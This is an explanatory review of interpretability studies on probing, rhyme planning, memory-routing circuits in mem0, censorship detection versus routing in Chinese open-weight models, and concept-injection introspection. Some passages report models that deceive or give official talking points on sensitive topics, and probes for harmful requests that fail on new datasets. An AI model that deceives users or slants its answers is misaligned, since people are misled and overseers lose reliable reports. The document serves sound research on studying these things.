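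The choice of control is open to debate. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the random task because it gives a word the same label everywhere, whereas real labels depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. Ma and Rui instead used ordinary text and neighbouring positions as controls.

A selective probe still shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense using sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on varied tenses and 50% for guessing.

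Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when those vectors were random. But the networks also retained irrelevant information when they didn't start with such vectors. In an artificial task, they had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random later in some strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this information. These were simple recurrent networks, so the result may not apply to small transformers.

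Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a close parallel to the rhyme case in two-layer transformers that learn to close nested brackets. A probe could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions it used had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. Like most of the rhyming models, these networks depended on attending directly to the relevant earlier token. Further tests suggested that the nesting information may still help to guide attention.

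The type of intervention also affects how much a null result can show. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) pushed the activations of Pythia models along the direction a probe had learned. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was no greater than that of random pushes, although the probes were almost perfect throughout. But the best direction for reading a variable may not be the one the model uses, so a failed push is weak evidence that the variable is unused. Ma and Rui's patches replaced the whole activation vector, including anything the probe had missed.

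Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B would count as planning their rhymes at the newline under the probe-only standard used in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

### What small models lack

Most of these models can rhyme, but they do not use the newline to do so. Patching the last word redirected the rhyme in 59% of samples in Llama-3 1B and 37% in Gemma-3 1B, and in at least 78% in the 3B and 4B models of those families. These models evidently take the rhyme from the last word itself.

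In the two smallest Qwen3 models, patching the last word changed the rhyme in only 1% of samples at 0.6B and 15% at 1.7B, so the experiment doesn't show where they get a rhyme from. They may rhyme too rarely for the test to work. Maar and colleagues found that even the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B rhymed slightly less often than the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B.

Among the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. The larger Llama-3.1 70B appears not to use the newline, so size alone does not determine whether a model uses it. This points to differences in training or architecture.

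A small model that doesn't use the rhyme information at the newline can still prepare for a rhyme in advance by relying on the word it has to match. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line. The steering also changed earlier words in the second line, so that they led towards the new rhyme.

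## A memory-routing circuit in a model with 0.6 billion parameters

The smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has very few planning features for "an", and patching did not show where its rhymes come from. But in a study of agent memory, Mao and colleagues (2026) found a circuit in this model that clearly affects its output. The circuit helps determine what happens to a stored fact when a new one arrives. They found no similar circuit for extracting facts from a conversation or for using them in an answer, and concluded that small models route memories before they can reliably handle the contents.

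### Write, Manage and Read

Information carries over from one conversation with a language model to the next only if a program stores it. Mao and colleagues mainly studied mem0, a memory system that uses the model for three operations. In Write, the model reads a conversation and lists facts about the user. In Manage, it compares a new fact with a stored one and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. In Read, it answers a question using memories that a search retrieved.

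In one failure, the memory held a fact about the user's car, and the new fact was a preference about hiking. The system should have kept both because they are unrelated, but Qwen-3 0.6B returned UPDATE, which replaced the fact about the car with the hiking preference. This mistake is possible because mem0's search returns the five closest stored facts with no minimum similarity. When the store is small, even the closest fact may be unrelated to the new one, and the model has to detect this. UPDATE is a valid reply, so the program raises no error, and the loss shows only if the user later asks about the car.

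*MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in several memory systems, describes related damage in mem0. In one case, an update changed the date of a memory about an artwork made "last week" from August to October.

### Tracing the circuits

Mao and colleagues drew their material from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long conversation histories. They built short prompts that end partway through the model's reply, where the next token is the reply's first informative word. For each operation and model size, they sampled 200 prompts that the model had handled correctly.

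The researchers built a transcoder feature graph for each prompt, using Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders, to find the features that most influenced the next token. They took the 20 strongest features from each graph, counted how often each recurred across prompts, and followed the connections between recurring features from layer to layer. One common Write path in the 8B model runs through layers 22, 28, 34 and 35. Finally, they set the ten most recurrent features to zero on the held-out 30% of prompts, which left 60 prompts per test.

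The result of this last step is the causal gap. Let Δp be the change in the probability of the model's original top token when a set of features is zeroed. Then:

causal gap = | average Δp for circuit features − average Δp for random features |

For Manage at 0.6B, zeroing the circuit features lowered the probability by 0.209 on average, while zeroing random features raised it by 0.050. The gap is therefore 0.259. (The paper's written definition subtracts one absolute value from the other, which would give 0.159, but its published figures follow the formula above. The effect is clear either way.)

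| Model | Manage (95% interval) | Write (95% interval) | Read (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.259 (0.198 to 0.321) | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.011) | 0.012 (−0.005 to 0.029) |
| 4B | 0.417 (0.341 to 0.492) | 0.697 (0.601 to 0.789) | 0.374 (0.264 to 0.484) |
| 8B | 0.172 (0.108 to 0.237) | 0.224 (0.131 to 0.318) | 0.142 (0.085 to 0.200) |
| 14B | 0.048 (0.021 to 0.075) | 0.351 (0.271 to 0.432) | 0.146 (0.094 to 0.198) |

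At 0.6B, only Manage had a detectable effect. Zeroing the Write and Read features raised the probability of the original token very slightly. At 4B, all three gaps were clear. In a replication with Gemma-3 models, the routing signal also appeared at a smaller size, with a routing signal at 1B and content signals only at 4B.

In models with 4B or more parameters, the Write and Read circuits share a group of late-layer features that Mao and colleagues call a hub. The hub doesn't seem to hold content, although they call Write and Read content operations. When they copied the activations of ten hub features from one Read prompt into another in the 8B model, the top prediction changed in 110 of 200 cases, but never to the other prompt's answer. They think the hub governs how far the model relies on the memories in its prompt. If so, the 0.6B model may lack this control but still be able to copy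 a fact from a memory.

### A second memory system changes the order

Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with A-MEM, which stores each memory as a note with keywords and tags and links it to other notes. An early version of their paper reported that the routing circuit appears before the content circuits under A-MEM, as it does under mem0. In the revised version, Write is also causal at 0.6B under A-MEM. The order therefore depends on the interface, and the revised paper limits its claim about order to mem0.

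One possible reason is the way the prompts end. The mem0 Write prompt ends with the word "User", so the next token will often be a verb such as "has" or "likes". The A-MEM prompt ends at the start of a list of keywords, so the next token is already part of the content. Because the causal gap is measured only on the next token, it could miss a fact that the model states a word or two later under mem0. Manage doesn't have this problem, because the first token of the reply is usually enough to identify the decision.

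### What "no detectable signal" covers

The method also covers only the MLP blocks, and Mao and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed when they zeroed features. Attention heads typically copy names and dates from earlier text, as in the induction circuit. If the 0.6B model extracts facts mainly by copying them, this method could easily miss the copying.

Another limit is that the test always zeroes only the ten strongest features, so it can miss a circuit whose effect is spread across many. Suppose a token has log-odds of 5, which is a probability of 99.3%. If ten features each contribute 0.5 to the log-odds, zeroing all ten lowers the probability to 50%. If a hundred features each contribute 0.05, their total contribution is the same, but zeroing ten of them lowers the probability only to 98.9%.

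The 0.6B model's top 30 Write features are spread across ten layers with no concentration in any of them, while the 4B model's top 30 lie across seven layers, with eight in the last layer alone. The 14B model's gap for Manage is 0.048, well below the 0.6B model's 0.259, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the larger model distributing the computation over more features. Computation spread over many features could also explain the missing Write and Read signals in the 0.6B model.

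A test with a larger budget gives some evidence on this. For each model, Mao and colleagues selected enough Write and Read features to cover 80% of the measured influence, set them to zero, and ran the full memory system on all 500 questions. Fact recall here means that the correct fact entered the memory store.

| Model | Fact recall before → after zeroing | Correct answers before → after zeroing |
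|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54.0% → 53.6% | 34.0% → 33.6% |
| 4B | 83.8% → 79.4% | 56.2% → 53.4% |
| 8B | 90.0% → 24.0% | 57.4% → 42.8% |
| 14B | 92.2% → 96.8% | 58.6% → 59.8% |

Zeroing this larger set made almost no difference at 0.6B, so the small budget is probably not the whole explanation. But the 14B model's recall went up, yet Mao and colleagues do not conclude that the 14B model has no extraction circuit. The 4B model lost only 4.4 points of recall, although it had the largest causal gap for Write. Perhaps the 4B model began its sentences differently, since "User owns a dog" stores the same fact as "User has a dog". The result at 0.6B therefore doesn't settle whether that model has a content circuit.

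Mao and colleagues argue that poor transcoders cannot explain the missing circuits at 0.6B, because the model still made the same top prediction 98.7% of the time when transcoders replaced its MLP blocks. However, if the correction for the transcoders' error was active during this check, agreement would be high even if the features captured very little, and the missing computation could be in the correction.

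### Correct answers without a content circuit

The 0.6B model stores the right fact for 54% of the questions and answers 34% of them correctly. The answers are free-form and concern a particular user's history, so guessing is unlikely to explain that many correct ones. The model extracts and uses facts some of the time, yet tracing found no circuit for either operation under mem0. In the planning and rhyming cases, researchers found the reverse, a signal without the behaviour.

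Mao and colleagues tested the Write and Read features only on prompts that the model had handled correctly, so its many failures can't explain why zeroing those features had no effect. The computation that produced the correct answers must lie partly outside the ten features, either in other MLP features or in the attention heads. This is evidence that the 0.6B model lacks the concentrated circuit found at 4B, but not that it has no circuit for content.

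Another result shows that the 0.6B model's Write and Read features can affect its fact recall. When Mao and colleagues multiplied the larger set of features by five, recall fell from 54.0% to 21.8%, while boosting random features changed it by less than one point. But multiplying by ten left recall at 54.6%. The 4B model showed the same pattern, with recall dropping to 21.8% as well at five times and recovering to 86.6% at ten times. It is unclear why a larger multiplier would do less harm, so these results provide little evidence about how either model normally works.

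Training also affects what a model of this size can do. MemOS's developers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to extract and organise memories for their own memory system. By their own figures, it scored 0.675 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 0.768 for the ordinary Qwen3-32B. This makes it unlikely that 0.6 billion parameters are too few for extracting facts, though it doesn't show how the untuned model works.

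### Is the routing any good?

The 0.6B model makes routing decisions in its visible output, and zeroing the Manage circuit's features makes those decisions less likely, so the circuit is not an example of a hidden ability. The car example shows that these decisions can be bad. The circuit therefore seems to drive unreliable behaviour, but Mao and colleagues traced it only on correct decisions. Directly linking it to the failure in the car example would require zeroing the same features there and checking whether UPDATE became less likely.

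A causal gap also doesn't measure how often the model is right. A model that answered UPDATE every time would be correct whenever an update was needed. A researcher who kept only those prompts would find features that strongly promote UPDATE, and the gap could be large even though the model never used the facts. Mao and colleagues do report separate features for different decisions at 0.6B, which is some evidence against such a crude rule, but a model can have a feature for each option and still choose badly between them.

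Direct tests of memory management suggest that even larger Qwen models do it poorly. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a conversation and the correct earlier memories, then asked which entries to add or delete. Qwen3-4B scored 12.9 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 12.0. The task is hard for every model, and the best scored only 31.7. Part of the score depends on writing good new entries, which is closer to Write than to routing. But deletions only require picking the right entries, and on those alone the two Qwen3 models scored about 13, while the best models reached 41.

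The closest comparison below one billion parameters uses a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. *Enhancing Virtual Agents through SLMs and Edge-Computing* (Hadjiliasi and Nisiotis, 2026) describes a memory system for characters in virtual worlds. With this model, the system answered 72.8% of questions about stored facts correctly but handled corrections poorly. The design contributes to this weakness because the system keeps both the old fact and the corrected one, so the model has to work out which is current when it answers.

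In both studies, the models were better at using stored facts than at keeping them up to date. Qwen3-4B answered 88% of the questions correctly when Tao and colleagues supplied the right memories, but only 44% when it had to build and search the memory itself. Routing circuits may be easier to detect in small models, but these results are no evidence that small models are better at routing than at reading.

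## Models that recognise a sensitive topic without acting on it

Some language models, mostly from Chinese developers, refuse political questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, or answer them with official talking points. A model has to distinguish these questions from others to treat them differently, but it could also distinguish them and still answer as usual. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared what models detect with how they answer in nine open-weight models of 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters from five laboratories.

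### Detection, routing and generation

Frank divides the process into three stages. In detection, the model's activations differ between sensitive questions and others. In routing, a learned process selects a policy for the detected topic, such as answering directly, refusing or reframing the question. In generation, the model writes text that follows the policy. Frank infers the routing stage from the effects of interventions and presents the three stages as a description of the process, not as separate parts of the model.

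Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. Qwen2.5-7B used official framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1-7B in 78%. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate in 88% and never used official framing. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%.

### Why a perfect probe score can be empty

To test detection, Frank took 24 sensitive questions on six topics and paired each with a control question on another subject. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly in all nine models, at every layer tested. In Qwen3-8B, though, probes did equally well at separating food from technology and geography from music. A probe even scored 100% from layer 3 onwards when Frank shuffled the labels at random. All of these scores were measured on the prompts used to train the probes.

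The reason is geometrical. Each activation vector in Qwen3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, far more than there are prompts. Take 100 prompts, and suppose that the first number is 1 for the first prompt and 0 for all the others, the second number is 1 only for the second prompt, and so on up to the hundredth. Now label each prompt by tossing a coin. A probe can give number i a weight of +1 if prompt i came up heads and −1 if it came up tails, and ignore the remaining 3,996 numbers. The score of prompt i is then:

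w · x_i = w_i = +1 for heads, −1 for tails

The plane w · x = 0 therefore separates heads from tails without error. The same method works for all 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible labellings.

Real activations are less tidy, but if none of the 100 vectors is a weighted sum of the others, a change of coordinates brings them into exactly this form without affecting whether a plane can separate them. We should therefore expect a perfect score with 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, whatever the labels.

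The example also shows that testing a probe on a new prompt can expose an empty score. In this simplified case, a new prompt has 0 in all of the first hundred positions, so the coin-toss probe scores it 0 and can only guess. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to studies from 2018 and 2019, including Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks.

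### Testing the probe on a new topic

Frank therefore trained each probe on five of the six topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for every topic. A probe can pass this test only if sensitive questions on different topics have something in common. In a related test that left out mixed groups of prompts, shuffled labels gave about 50% accuracy, while the real labels gave 73% to 100%.

The table shows how eight of the models scored on held-out topics, each at its best layer. An automated judge rated the slant of their answers to 16 Chinese-language questions from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points). The averages exclude refusals.

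| Model | Accuracy on held-out topics | Average slant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 5.00 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 4.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.9% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 3.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 91.7% (94.8% elsewhere in the paper) | 1.08 |

The differences in accuracy depend on very few prompts. A single error in a topic with eight prompts lowers the average to 97.9%. (The printed topic sizes add up to only 24 prompts, but the scores fit topics twice as large.) Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the scores. When Frank instead averaged over a fixed range of middle and late layers, six models stayed within six points of their best score, but Phi-4-mini fell to 83.3% and GLM-4-9B to 78.8%.

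Probes trained on shuffled labels also fail on held-out data in other fields. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to judge whether medical answers were correct. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels.

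### A detector for China would also pass

Testing on held-out topics guards against chance, but not against a shortcut that works for every topic. Frank's second paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), for example, pairs a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with a control question about the Berlin Wall in 1989, and a question about Xi Jinping with one about Vladimir Putin. The sensitive prompts concern China and the controls do not, so a probe that had learned only to detect China would generalise perfectly from five topics to the sixth.

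Harmless questions about China, such as ones about its rivers, would be a stricter control. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, the probe in Qwen3-8B gave the same keyword different scores in different contexts, so it seems to respond to more than isolated words. But 17 prompts are too few to establish that it responds to political sensitivity.

A shared shortcut can make probe results badly misleading. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy under cross-validation, far better than with shuffled labels, but task format explained the entire result.

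Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but often failed on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe on Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 99.5% to 29%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

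In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A single direction per model separated harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.982, and the mean stayed above 0.96 on datasets not used to fit the directions. Llorente-Saguer first had to remove the final punctuation from every prompt, because a closing full stop alone separated the original datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

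The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted correct classifications, which depend on a fixed cut-off between harmful and harmless. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, and the ranking can hold on a new dataset even when the old cut-off no longer works.

### Yi-1.5-9B and a better example

Frank's main example of a model that detects a sensitive topic without acting on it is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. It refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese, although probes detected the topic with high accuracy. Frank concludes that the model never learned a policy for acting on the topic during training.

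The published evidence for this is thin. Frank left Yi out of the nine main models because of data quality problems, and the paper reports no held-out score for it. Without that score, the high accuracy could be meaningless, since shuffled labels can also produce it.

Yi has no slant score either, and a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a model does not censor. Frank makes this point about the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of the 16 Chinese-language questions. The newer Qwen3.5-9B refused none, but its answers received the highest possible slant score.

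GLM-4-9B is a better example because it has both a held-out score and human-reviewed answers. It refused 12% of the reviewed questions, so the behaviour is rare but not absent. GLM-Z1-9B is a natural comparison because it has the same developer, size and architecture but different post-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both models distinguish the sensitive questions, but the average slant was 1.08 for GLM-4-9B and 3.75 for GLM-Z1-9B.

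The comparison has a weakness because the slant scores come from one automated judge, which tends to label answers evasive when people do not. In a separate check of 96 answers, the judge marked 43 as evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of those. Human reviewers confirmed GLM-4-9B's neutral record but did not review GLM-Z1-9B.

The language of the question also affects whether GLM-Z1-9B expresses the knowledge it has. The model gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused to discuss some of the same topics in Chinese.

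### Evidence for a learned route

If detecting a sensitive topic doesn't alone determine a model's answer, something must connect detection to the answer. Frank intervened on the direction that separates sensitive questions from controls, which changed how at least three of four models answered. Intervening on sentiment, formality or random directions had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, intervening on the sensitivity direction also made the model confuse the historical events themselves, so that direction evidently carries knowledge about the topic as well as any signal that it is sensitive.

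In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank used political questions and harmful requests to look for the components involved. The main test, activation interchange, applies activation patching to one attention head at a time, in both directions between a sensitive prompt and its control. A head may help to start the route if the control's activations make the control's answer more likely after the sensitive prompt, and the reverse swap makes that answer less likely after the control prompt.

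Frank ran the full set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B. In each model, one head in an early or middle layer acted as a "gate", and switching it off weakened the contributions of most of the later heads tested. In Qwen3-8B, the average reduction was 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

A single gate accounts for only a small part of the effect. Swapping its activations closed 8.4% of the gap between the sensitive and control prompts in Gemma-2-2B, 3.4% in Phi-4-mini and 1.1% in Qwen3-8B. Intervening on groups of heads clearly changed the written answers in Phi-4-mini but had almost no effect on them in Gemma-2-2B. Frank therefore describes the gate as a trigger within a more widely distributed process.

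An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reported the same motif in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from six laboratories. The current version makes a weaker claim. In nine of the twelve models, Frank only screened for candidate heads, and the paper does not claim that these heads correspond to one another. The screens are consistent with a common mechanism across model sizes, but the evidence for a gate that influences later heads comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

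### Independent evidence on training and size

Both papers are by one researcher, Frank, whose own corrections show how unreliable small tests of this kind are. A first survey with eight prompts per condition suggested that many models treated Chinese political topics differently from matching Western ones. With 32 prompts, most of these differences disappeared, and one model's difference fell from 88 percentage points to 9.

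Independent work supports the broader idea that a model can recognise content before it learns to act on it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) covers the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. A probe detected moral content at all 25 stages examined, and the directions that carry it had almost reached their final pretraining form before post-training began.

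The refusal direction developed differently. Its cosine similarity with the closest precursor in the base model was only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Post-training therefore seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism on top of existing recognition. Refusal in the OLMo-3 family depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while in the Llama-3.1 family it appears to use broader moral content.

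Llorente-Saguer found a similar pattern in smaller models, where harmful intent was about equally readable in base models, instruction-tuned versions and versions that other people had modified to stop refusing. The study did not measure refusal rates, so the difference in behaviour is an assumption based on how each version was made. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three post-training methods in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal.

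*The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, attributes the suppression more to the training recipe than to model size. Among 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and suppression was 0.169 and not statistically significant (p = 0.517). Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Model size may still affect how easily a signal can be read. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters on censored political topics. A judge graded their answers deceptive on most questions, and the smaller models deceived more often. Probes separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in models with 9 billion parameters or more, but only 0.61 to 0.80 in the 2-billion-parameter model. So the smallest model deceived often but had a weak signal of deception, the reverse of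 what Frank describes in Yi.

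## A 32-billion-parameter model that denies an injected concept

The models in Frank's experiments could find the sensitive topic in the prompt. Concept injection is a harder test because the experimenter changes the model's activations without changing the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Lindsey's experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. When they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, its most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. But an injection made "yes" slightly more likely, and much more likely under other prompts.

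The work began in December 2025, when Theia Pearson-Vogel, known online as vgel, reported results for two concepts, "cat" and "bread", in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. The later paper extends the test to nine concepts.

### Injecting a concept into the cache

When a transformer processes a token, each attention head computes a key and a value for it. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that position, and the value is the information they copy from it. Programs that run language models store the keys and values in a KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the cache as follows:

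1. They add a steering vector to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers, at strength 20, while the model processes the first user message and a fixed reply that contains only a pair of brackets.
2. They keep the resulting keys and values and remove the vector.
3. The unsteered model processes a second user message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message, and then the opening words of a reply, "The answer is".
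4. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token.

Each vector comes from pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about the concept and the other asking it to talk about anything. The vector is the main direction in which the model's activations differ between the two sets of prompts.

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continued while the model replied. Removing the vector before the question rules out two explanations for a correct answer. The model cannot infer the injection from strange text it has written, because the conversation is identical in both conditions. The vector also cannot directly raise the probability of "yes", because it is no longer active when the model answers. The researchers measure the probability of a single token, so the model cannot reason in writing first.

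The design rules out leakage from an active vector, but the concept remains in the cache. Every later token can attend to the altered keys and values, so the concept could still influence the answer without any part of the model detecting the change.

The main prompt also contradicts itself by stating that half of the trials contain an injected thought and then that a concept has been injected into the current message. The same text appears in trials with and without an injection, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it makes the baseline hard to interpret.

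### A shift too small to see by sampling

With the main prompt alone, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The researchers then added a document to the first message. The document argues that a transformer can access its earlier internal states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With it, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

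The changes in log-odds are:

default: log(0.003 / 0.997) − log(0.002 / 0.998) ≈ 0.4

with the document: log(0.399 / 0.601) − log(0.008 / 0.992) ≈ 4.4

An experimenter who only sampled answers would almost certainly miss the default shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probabilities p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of samples needed in each condition is roughly:

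n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 0.2% and 0.3%, this gives about 39,000 samples per condition, and for 0.8% and 39.9% it gives 13. The 39,000 figure is sensitive to rounding. The blog post put the baseline for the same prompt at 0.150%, and detecting a rise from there to 0.3% would need about 16,000 samples. As vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reading the probabilities directly avoids the problem.

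The document raises the model's general tendency to say "yes", and it also makes the injection's effect on the log-odds about ten times larger. The shift of 0.4 in the default log-odds would alone have raised "yes" from 0.8% to only about 1.2%. The injection's effect may be larger because the researchers inject the concept over the whole first message, so a longer message stores it at more positions.

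To test this, vgel replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. The table compares the results, with the changes in log-odds calculated from the published probabilities.

| Injected concept and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, default | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Bread, default | 0.150% | 0.193% | 0.3 |
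| Cat, document | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| Bread, document | 0.757% | 20.2% | 3.5 |
| Cat, filler | 0.020% | 4.2% | 5.4 |
| Nine concepts, default | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Nine concepts, document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.4 |
| Nine concepts, filler | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.8 |

vgel concluded that length alone could not explain the document's effect, because "yes" reached 53% with the document and only 4% with the filler. In log-odds, though, the filler increased the effect of the "cat" injection slightly more than the document did. The final probability was lower because the model started from a much lower baseline. The nine-concept average supports vgel's conclusion better, since there the document's shift is clearly larger.

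The smallest shifts in the blog post may also be rounding errors. All of its shifts are close to multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the program stored the logits at low precision. The default shift for "bread" would then be only two rounding steps. The paper's average over many vectors is more reliable.

### What changed between versions

The main figures changed little after the blog post. The first version of *Latent Introspection*, published by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in February 2026, gave 39.2% for the prompted result. The paper's abstract for the ICML conference and its latest version both give 39.9%.

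Other changes affect the interpretation. Earlier abstracts said the researchers had given the model "accurate information" about introspection, while the latest says the document argues that introspection is possible. The number of prompt conditions rose from 16 to 24. The researchers also retested two larger models with three sets of vectors instead of one. vgel and colleagues had written that neither responded as strongly overall as the 32B model, but in the latest version Qwen2.5-72B is more accurate than the 32B model under the main prompt with the document.

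The paper also withdraws vgel's claim in the blog post that the model could detect a vector for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow when developers fine-tune a model on insecure code. In the later tests, this vector raised "yes" by 2.0 percentage points on questions about injection, but by 16.6 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer.

### Controls that could not have moved

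Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for yes-bias by asking 34 control questions after the same injections. On 24 factual questions with clear answers, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points under the main prompt. *Introspection or entropy?* tests for the same bias in other open models.

This control has the same weakness as Lindsey's. The model is almost certain of the answers, so a general bias toward "yes" could be as large as the main effect and still go undetected. In the blog post, "yes" had an average probability of 0.001% on questions whose answer is no. Adding 4.4 to the log-odds would raise that to about 0.08%, a change of less than 0.2 points. Questions whose answer is yes have the same problem, because the probability of "yes" is already close to 100%.

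The blog post's figures allow a fairer comparison in log-odds. With the document in the prompt, injecting "cat" raised "yes" on the control questions from 0.001% to 0.005%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 0.003%. Those are shifts of roughly 1.6 and 1.1, though the probabilities are so heavily rounded that the true values could be quite different. The shifts on the question about injection were 5.0 and 3.5. A general bias toward "yes" probably contributes to the prompted effect but doesn't explain most of it. Such a bias could account for all of the default shift, which was only 0.4.

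The probability of "yes" can change more when the model is uncertain of the answer. On six questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it changed by at most 8.0 points. On four questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, it changed more on these four questions than on the question about injection. A change of 25.8 points requires a shift of at least 1.1 in log-odds, so injections can clearly affect answers to unrelated questions. The shift with the document was still larger, at 39.1 points.

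The researchers also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Across 16 of the prompt conditions, noise raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. In one condition, noise raised it by 10.9 points and the concept vectors by 45.1. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain the effect. However, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little overlap with the directions a model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. The test doesn't rule out that any meaningful vector, such as one for a writing style, would make the model more likely to say "yes".

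The choice of concepts may also have inflated the detection results. vgel and colleagues say they picked the nine from a longer list, partly because the model detected them well.

### Telling the concepts apart

The researchers tested whether the model could identify the injected concept, which it could not do if it detected only a general disturbance. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list between trials and used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the digits. A tendency to say "love" after a "love" injection would not be enough to answer correctly, because the model had to find the matching number.

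They measured the result as mutual information, which is the number of bits that the model's guess G reveals about the injected concept C:

I(C; G) = H(G) − H(G | C)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the guess, and H(G | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the injected concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Under the main prompt, the model reached 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of the 24 conditions reached 1.66 bits. For comparison, a model that could only sort the nine concepts into groups of four and five would score 0.99 bits, and one that could sort them into three equal groups would score 1.58 bits.

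The results varied widely between concepts. In the 1.05-bit condition, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the injected concept, and gave "truth" 95.6% when "truth" was injected. But these two were also its usual wrong guesses, and together they received three-quarters of the probability across all trials. The model gave "death" less probability after a "death" injection than it did on average. Across the nine concepts, the correct answer received about 30% of the probability, compared with 11% for guessing.

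"Cats" and "bread" scored below 1% in this condition, and the model never identified them even in the best condition. But injecting "cat" had produced a 53% probability of "yes" in the blog post. So a model that detects an injection doesn't always identify its content.

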